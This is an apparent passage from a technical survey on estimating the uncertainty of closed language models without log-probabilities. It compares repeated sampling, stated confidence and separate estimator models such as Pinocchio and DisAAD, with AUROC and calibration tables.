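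| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different places clicked | 0.608–0.702 | 0.507–0.684 | 0.557–0.782 |
| Semantic entropy of the clicks | 0.608–0.704 | 0.507–0.690 | 0.557–0.766 |
| Similarity of the answers' text | 0.603–0.706 | 0.383–0.663 | 0.624–0.734 |
| Share of samples near the main click | 0.619–0.798 | 0.508–0.731 | 0.596–0.791 |
| Stated confidence, one step | 0.556–0.723 | 0.478–0.695 | 0.636–0.966 |
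| Stated confidence, two steps | 0.618–0.770 | 0.520–0.648 | 0.740–0.959 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.592–0.649 | 0.479–0.666 | 0.516–0.703 |
| Altered screenshots | 0.590–0.709 | 0.483–0.669 | 0.699–0.875 |

The share of samples near the main click was the best method in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and one of the two forms of stated confidence was best in the other six. Most of the AUROC values are modest. At an AUROC of 0.70, a randomly chosen wrong click still gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen right one about 30% of the time.

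Gemini's 0.966 is the highest figure, but it should be interpreted cautiously. Nearly all the scores on that dataset fell into two groups. Clicks in the low-risk group were right 95% of the time and those in the high-risk group 2% of the time, which Kumar and colleagues consider a real signal. But they also report that about half of the calls to Gemini returned no stated confidence, and those values may not be missing at random.

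Kumar and colleagues found that the ranking of the eight methods on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B did not reliably predict their ranking on each closed model. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.08, with individual values from -0.76 to 0.88. Developers therefore have to test the methods on the closed model itself, using tasks whose right answers they know. Combining methods didn't reliably help either, since averaging two scores beat the best single score in only 10 of 36 tests.

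Such testing is expensive for a student, though a company can afford it. One of the four datasets cost $85.75 to run on GPT-5.4 and $54.79 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with part of the work done in cheaper batches. Running it on Gemini entirely in batches was projected to cost about $11.

The benchmark tests single clicks without tools, which is harder than normal use. GPT-5.4 hit 36.7% of the targets on the professional-software dataset, compared with 85.4% when it could zoom in on the image. The AUROC values may also differ for agents that carry out whole tasks.

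### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning seems to make stated confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. The prompt told it to work out an answer, consider how sure it was, and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

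The table shows results for three pairs of models on two sets of factual questions. Each cell gives the ordinary model's figure first, then the reasoning model's.

| Ordinary and reasoning model | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 / 0.042 | 0.769 / 0.782 | 0.297 / 0.195 | 0.720 / 0.749 |
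| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.084 / 0.029 | 0.675 / 0.777 | 0.246 / 0.209 | 0.643 / 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 / 0.104 | 0.749 / 0.763 | 0.302 / 0.288 | 0.721 / 0.743 |

GLM-Z1's confidence was better than GLM-4's by both measures on NonambigQA, even though it answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 64%), so higher accuracy does not explain the whole gain. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on and became worse when the researchers removed passages in which the model explored alternatives or reconsidered. Ordinary models improved when the prompt contained examples of this kind of reasoning.

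The improvement is mostly in calibration. AUROC rose by only 0.013 to 0.029 for two of the pairs. On the hardest questions, the non-mathematical part of the multiple-choice set SuperGPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen, GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep reached only 0.537 to 0.572, so their confidence was of little use for picking out wrong answers.

The multiple-choice format often raises ordinary models' AUROC somewhat. Yoon and colleagues noticed that such a model tends to state 95% confidence when the answer it worked out is among the options, and to pick the nearest option and state 85% when it is not. An answer missing from the options is good evidence of a mistake, but this evidence is unavailable to users whose questions have no options.

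By contrast, in the study of long-form answers described earlier, reasoning lowered the AUROC of token probabilities by 23.3%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable, but together they suggest that stated confidence may be a better measure of uncertainty for reasoning models than the answer's log-probabilities.

Like those log-probabilities, stated confidence belongs to a single run. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes it as a draw from π(c | x, r, a), the model's distribution over confidence values c given the question x, the reasoning r and the answer a. A single stated confidence therefore may not reflect whether another run would have led to a different answer. A customer can average the value over several runs, but this costs as much as sampling.

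These comparisons used models with about 32 billion parameters, and the good results on reasoning models do not show that every model can report its own uncertainty. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the much smaller open model Gemma 3 4B gave the highest confidence for 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right, and its AUROC was 0.554.

### Comparisons with log-probabilities on the same model

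Whether a customer needs log-probabilities depends on how they measured uncertainty before. Someone who already samples ten answers to compute semantic entropy can estimate it without log-probabilities by counting how many answers share each meaning. The results of Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this switch neither reduces accuracy nor costs more money.

Someone who estimated uncertainty from a single response usually has to pay for more answers, but may not lose accuracy. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The two best methods overall, Deg and EigV, need only the text of several answers. Both calculate how similar each pair of answers is, which Deg uses to measure how close the answers are to one another and EigV uses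 to estimate how many distinct groups they form.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports the AUROC of two methods for scoring answers from GPT-4.1, a closed model: P(True), which normally requires log-probabilities, and a similarity method like Deg. The outcome varied with the questions.

| Questions | P(True) | Similarity of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
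| CSQA | 0.743 | 0.644 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.697 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.564 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.766 |

Without P(True), a customer would have lost most of their ability to spot wrong answers on SciQ, but on SimpleQA, sampling repeated answers would have worked better than P(True). A likely reason is that GPT-4.1 rarely varies its answers to science exam questions, so there is little disagreement between samples to measure. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and an invented answer is more likely to change from one sample to the next.

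Results for the open models in the benchmark by Kumar and colleagues were similarly split. The best logit-based score had a higher AUROC than the best sampling-based score in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and a lower one in the other 7. The largest difference was for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on professional software, where the logit-based score reached 0.804 and the sampling-based score 0.505, about the same as guessing. Methods that used the model's internal states were best in 13 of the 16 combinations, but customers of closed models could not have used these methods even when log-probabilities were available.

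Log-probabilities are hardest to replace in labelling. Suppose a company classifies 100 messages by sampling ten answers for each, and all ten agree for 60 of the messages. If the company wants to accept only the 30 safest labels automatically, it can't use the counts to choose among those 60. Log-probabilities would usually rank them. In one comparison, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* measured the accuracy of the labels that remain after a user rejects the least certain ones, averaged over all possible cutoffs. Sampling ranked first when the study drew straight lines between the cutoffs that the scores allow, but fourth when the study stopped assuming that users could choose a point between them. A published ranking can therefore make sampling look better than it would be in use.

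On difficult questions, neither kind of method may help much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested all three approaches on GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 questions from each benchmark. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among repeated answers, 0.21 for the average of ten stated confidences, and 0.19 for P(True), which is calculated from log-probabilities. Stated confidence did best on another measure, the average error rate as a user accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, even the most common answer was rarely right, and all the signals were weak. The researchers could read a stated confidence for only 3 of the 50 problems.

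Even when customers have access to log-probabilities, these can be badly calibrated. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, reports a calibration error of 0.549 for GPT-4o's token probabilities on a set of diagrams. On easier science questions, models usually had errors below 0.05. Stated confidence could also be badly calibrated, with an error of 0.477 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one set of university-level questions.

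Calibration error isn't always a fair basis for comparing the methods. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that it treats every score as a probability of being right, which is not what a token probability measures. The study also treats the prompt as part of the method. It measures the token probability of the same answer with no introduction, after "Answer:" and after "Guess:", and counts in how many of 20 settings the choice of introduction changes whether token probability or stated confidence performs better.

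### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If the bridge opened in 1932 but all ten answers give 1930, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation and note that semantic entropy does not help when a model has learned a common misconception or makes systematic reasoning errors.

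Small models may often repeat the same wrong answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 questions ten times. The model was right all ten times on 48.2% of the questions and wrong all ten times on 36.5%, though its wrong answers to a question may have differed from each other. A user who trusted complete agreement would be right 57% of the time (48.2 out of 84.7) if those wrong answers were always identical, and 100% of the time if they never were. The study reports an AUROC of 0.999 for repeated sampling, but it counts how many of the ten answers are correct, which requires knowing the right answer.

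Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have made errors of this kind in the computer-use benchmark. On the benchmark's easiest dataset, the model hit only 45% of the targets, while the four open models each hit about 88% or more. The number of different places it clicked had an AUROC of 0.507, so its clicks agreed about as well when wrong as when right. A consistent mistake in converting screenshot positions into coordinates would produce this pattern, though Kumar and colleagues do not identify the cause.

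A model that gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample also assigns that answer a high probability, so log-probabilities would not reveal the error. Its stated confidence could in principle be lower, since a model may rate a question as difficult even if it always gives the same answer. But the models that Tian and colleagues tested in 2023 had their largest calibration errors on questions about common misconceptions.

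Another possible remedy is to reword the question, which might remove a mistake that depends on the wording. Kumar and colleagues found that three rewordings of the instruction were a weaker signal than five repetitions of the original on most datasets. Rewording had an AUROC of 0.479 on the dataset where Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its clicks.

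## 2025 and 2026: separate models that estimate a closed model's uncertainty

A customer can also run a second, open-weight model, the estimator, on their own machines, where they can train it and read all its probabilities. The estimator takes the question and the closed model's answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. This method requires only one answer from the closed model, and it might catch a mistake that the closed model makes every time. However, because the estimator is a different model, its score may be a poor measure of how uncertain the closed model was.

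### Borrowed confidence in 2023

The use of a separate model to estimate a closed model's uncertainty dates from when GPT-4 returned no log-probabilities. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) took answers from closed models and confidence from Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 and the closed models answered the same multiple-choice questions, from 12 sets on subjects such as law, medicine and algebra. The confidence was the probability Llama 2 gave to its own choice. If GPT-4 chose B and Llama 2, without seeing that answer, chose C with a probability of 0.8, GPT-4's answer received a confidence of 0.8.

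The table shows the AUROC for each source of confidence.

| Model that answered | Its stated confidence | Llama 2's confidence | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

For GPT-4, the confidence borrowed from Llama 2 was hardly better on its own than the confidence GPT-4 stated. Mixing the two helped because GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions, and Llama 2's probabilities ranked those tied answers. Giving Llama 2 a weight of only 0.001 produced most of the gain.

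The study's headline figures are higher, at up to 0.846 for GPT-4, but they measure average accuracy as a user accepts more answers, not AUROC. Random confidence scores would already get 0.735 on this measure, because that is GPT-4's accuracy.

According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the result occurs because questions that are hard for Llama 2 tend to be hard for GPT-4 too. The larger version of Llama 2, whose mistakes overlapped more with GPT-4's, gave better confidence estimates for GPT-4's answers. The overlap is only partial, so Llama 2's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738 for its own answers but 0.657 for GPT-4's.

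### Pinocchio: an estimator trained on graded answers

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator that reads the closed model's answer as well as the question. They collected 32,419 answers from seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-397B. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which include images. They preferred benchmarks on which strong models get 20% to 80% right, because an estimator cannot learn to recognise mistakes from examples that contain hardly any. They graded 15 benchmarks by matching answers to a reference and used GPT-5-mini to judge the other five. Refusals and empty responses counted as wrong.

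Each training example contains the name of the benchmark, the name of the model that answered, up to 1,500 characters of the question, up to 800 characters of the answer, and any image. It ends by asking whether the answer is correct, with the options "(i) No" and "(ii) Yes". The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to produce the option that matches the grade. To score a new answer, the estimator processes the text once, and the user compares the logits of the two options:

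P(correct) = exp(z_ii) / (exp(z_i) + exp(z_ii))

With logits of 1.2 for "i" and 2.2 for "ii", the probability is 0.73. The method is essentially P(True), except that a different model, trained for the task, judges the answer. Scoring one answer takes about a tenth of a second on one graphics processor.

Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.862 on new questions answered by the same seven models. Hayes and colleagues compared Pinocchio with other scores on 1,953 answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. Some scores in the table are recalibrated, meaning the researchers used graded answers to convert them into better probabilities.

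| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge, without training | 0.532 | 0.110 |
| Answer length | 0.566 | 0.028 |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.644 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence and length combined | 0.649 | 0.021 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio ranked answers far better than the other scores, but its probabilities were less accurate than the recalibrated ones. About half of the answers in the test were right. Even with Pinocchio's ranking, a user who wanted 90% of the accepted answers to be right could accept only 27% to 35% of the test answers without review, depending on the model.

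The main comparison was unfair to repeated sampling because the researchers sampled Qwen3-VL-8B instead of the models under test. They therefore ran a second comparison on 700 hard questions, sampling ten answers per question from the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was 0.476 for semantic entropy, 0.574 for the best sampling method, and 0.811 for Pinocchio. It was only 0.413 for Llama's average log-probability, so access to log-probabilities would not have helped.

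Llama answered only 21% of these questions correctly. The same semantic entropy program reached 0.740 on trivia questions. A competing method beat Pinocchio on three of the seven benchmarks in the hard set, although Llama gave only two to six right answers out of 100 on each of those three. The comparison shows that sampling can fail badly when questions are too hard for the model, but it doesn't show that Pinocchio is better on ordinary factual questions.

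### DisAAD: a small model that imitates the closed one

In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) present DisAAD, a method that doesn't need graded answers for training. They train a small open model, the proxy, to write like the closed model, and then measure how uncertain the proxy is about the closed model's text.

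The training data come from 100 prompts, half from real conversations and half from the dataset used for the test. The closed model answers each prompt 15 times, once at a temperature near zero and 14 times at a higher one. The researchers keep the first response and the nine that resemble it most. The proxy therefore learns the closed model's typical answers, but this filtering also removes some of the disagreement that would show the closed model's uncertainty.

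The proxy, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, learns to predict these responses token by token. A discriminator built on GPT-2 learns to distinguish the proxy's responses from the closed model's, and the proxy is penalised when the discriminator identifies its text. Training alternates between the two models until the discriminator can hardly tell the two sets of responses apart.

To score an answer, the user runs the closed model's text through the proxy as if the proxy were writing it. At each token, the method takes the K largest logits, replaces negative ones with zero, and treats the results αₖ as amounts of evidence for the possible tokens. With α₀ as their sum, it computes

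AU = −Σ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

EU = K / Σ (αₖ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. AU is high when several tokens have similar evidence, and EU is high when there is little evidence for any of them. The token's reliability is −AU × EU, and the answer's score is the average over the least reliable 20% of its tokens. Here are two cases with K = 2:

| Logits | Probabilities, ignoring other tokens | AU | EU | Reliability |
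|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 18 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.05 | -0.034 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.25 | -0.140 |

The probabilities are identical, but the method treats the second token as much less reliable because its logits are lower. Log-probabilities would not show this difference, since the softmax cancels out the absolute level of the logits. For the same reason, the proxy cannot learn GPT-4's absolute logits from GPT-4's text, so this part of the score reflects the proxy itself.

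Cui and colleagues tested the method on 800 questions each from TruthfulQA, a biomedical set (BioASQ) and a trivia set. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-4's answers.

| Score | TruthfulQA | BioASQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten GPT-4 answers | 0.496 | 0.658 | 0.576 |
| EigV, ten GPT-4 answers | 0.661 | 0.639 | 0.559 |
| Proxy, ordinary entropy | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Proxy, DisAAD score | 0.808 | 0.699 | 0.689 |

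For GPT-4, DisAAD did best on all three sets, though the proxy's ordinary entropy was almost as good on two of them. The sampling results are lower than the 0.790 average that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy on other models, so DisAAD's lead may be smaller elsewhere. For Llama 2's answers to trivia questions, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than DisAAD, at 0.658 against 0.650.

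### Question difficulty and the model's own uncertainty

A closed model's uncertainty, which depends on how it spreads probability over possible answers, can differ from a question's difficulty, which depends on how often models in general get it wrong. For example, a model that has memorised the opening date of an obscure bridge may put nearly all its probability on that date, even though most other models get it wrong. It may also spread its probability over several answers to a question that most models get right.

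The 2023 method gives any two GPT-4 answers to the same question the same score, so it can measure only the question's difficulty. DisAAD's score depends on the answer, but its link to the particular closed model is weak. In Cui and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, the proxy reached an AUROC of 0.778 without any training on GPT-4's responses and 0.808 after training. That gain is about as large as the reported margin of error. For the other two models they tested, training added 0.021 and 0.025. Most of the score's value therefore comes from the plausibility that an ordinary small model assigns to the answer, not from what the proxy has learned about GPT-4.

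Pinocchio also succeeds partly by detecting which questions are hard. Its input includes the benchmark's name, and the models' accuracy was 17% on one benchmark and 88% on another. Its AUROC falls from 0.863 to 0.850 without the model's name, and to 0.813 without the benchmark's name as well, so the benchmark's name matters more. A customer's own questions do not come from a named benchmark, so 0.813 is the more realistic figure for them.

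The AUROC also falls when the answers being compared have more in common. It averages 0.793 within a single benchmark. Hayes and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, using 397 questions that some models got right and others wrong. Pinocchio reached 0.726 on these. A score that measured only the question's difficulty would reach 0.5, so Pinocchio must use something in the answer. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, which suggests that obvious expressions of doubt are not the main clue.

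Pinocchio might instead have favoured the stronger models because of their names. To check, the researchers swapped answers between models but left the names in place. The scores followed the answers, with an AUROC of 0.705, so the names cannot be the whole explanation. But the swapped answers kept their original writing style, so Pinocchio may still have favoured the style of stronger models.

Pinocchio's training target is the grade, so it learns to predict correctness. These results do not show that it also measures the closed model's uncertainty. When a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, a good estimator should give that answer a low score, even though the model is not uncertain. A customer choosing which answers to check needs predictions of correctness, but they do not replace log-probabilities for a researcher studying the model itself.

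An outside estimator is at a disadvantage if a model has information about its own correctness that other models lack. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same prediction about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These similar scores are only weak evidence that Llama had no advantage, because it answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well. But other tests in the paper also showed no clear advantage for self-prediction.

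Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such an advantage in the models' internal states. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal representation of the question or another model's. Both kinds of classifier did equally well on ordinary test sets, where models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where the models disagreed, classifiers using the model's own states did better for factual knowledge but not for mathematics. An outside estimator may therefore be at the greatest disadvantage on obscure facts that one model has learned and another has not.

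### New subjects and updated models

Pinocchio's ranking works well on models it was not trained on. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 across thirteen such models from eight organisations, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GPT-6 Astra, which was released after the training, it was 0.804. This performance depends on a varied training set. When Pinocchio was trained on answers from only the four strongest models, its average AUROC over eleven unseen models was 0.649, and adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778.

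The probabilities carry over less well. On four unseen open models, the calibration error was 0.259. Hayes and colleagues reduced it to 0.058 by recalibrating with 100 graded answers per model.

New subjects are harder than the study's first test suggests. In that test, the researchers left five benchmarks out of the training set but kept similar ones. In one round, for example, they left out a set of mathematics problems with diagrams and kept two other such sets. The average AUROC was 0.875 on the omitted benchmarks and 0.877 on the rest. When the researchers left out whole subject areas, the ranking became worse and the calibration error rose to 0.271. Recalibration with about 100 graded answers reduced the error to 0.050 but could not restore the ranking.

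Xiao and colleagues found a similar problem with probabilities when they trained an estimator on exam questions and tested it on trivia. Its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of an estimator trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained estimator. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

Neither Pinocchio nor DisAAD has a published test on a model that the provider changed without notice. The results on unseen models suggest that Pinocchio would still rank answers fairly well after such an update, but its probabilities could become misleading, and the score would not reveal the change. DisAAD's proxy would keep imitating the old model, but it did nearly as well without imitation training, so an outdated imitation may do little harm. With either method, the customer has to keep grading a sample of recent answers.

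### When the closed model knows more than the estimator

An estimator that knows the right answer to a question can check the closed model's answer against it. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues showed the estimators the models' answers as well as the questions. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether either model's answers were correct, including Llama's own. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the exam questions right and Llama got 78.3%.

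Pinocchio is much smaller than the models whose uncertainty it estimates, and its size seems to matter little. The released version, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.861 on text questions, and the version with 8 billion reached 0.859 on text and images together. The larger version should have done clearly better if Pinocchio relied mainly on stored knowledge of the answers. It probably relies more on the type of question and on signs of problems in the response.

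Those signs are least useful on expert questions. Hayes and colleagues give two somewhat different sets of results by benchmark. In both, the results are best on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of general tasks, and worst on a version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The models answered about 17% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly, and Pinocchio gave between 50% and 63% of those correct answers a probability below 0.2. A user relying on it would therefore distrust many of the answers for which a strong model is most valuable. The opposite error is also common. On sets of chemistry, graduate-level science and professional questions, Pinocchio gave 17% to 22% of the wrong answers a probability above 0.8.

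Pinocchio cannot show where an answer goes wrong either. Its AUROC on individual reasoning steps was 0.53, close to guessing. A reviewer still has to check all of a flagged answer.

### Labelled answers, retraining and provider terms

Pinocchio needs graded answers, which are easy to obtain for exam questions and difficult for legal advice or open-ended reports. Training from scratch takes thousands of them. The estimator reached 91% of its full performance with 2,000 examples and 96% with 5,000. Customers can instead start from the released version and grade about 100 answers from their own work, provided that it already ranks those answers reliably. If it doesn't, Hayes and colleagues recommend further training. They trained only on English text, so customers working in other languages should expect to test it first.

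Training DisAAD requires no grades, but the customer has to collect at least 1,500 responses and train a separate proxy for each closed model. The customer still needs grades to check whether the score works and to choose a threshold.

Both methods also use a closed model's outputs to train another model, so customers have to check whether the provider's terms allow this. A ban on all training with outputs would cover both methods. A ban on building competing models would probably affect DisAAD more, because its proxy learns to write like the closed model, whereas Pinocchio only learns to judge answers. Providers worried about distillation also have more reason to object to the proxy. Using Pinocchio as released requires no new training, but recalibrating it means fitting a small statistical model to the closed model's graded answers.
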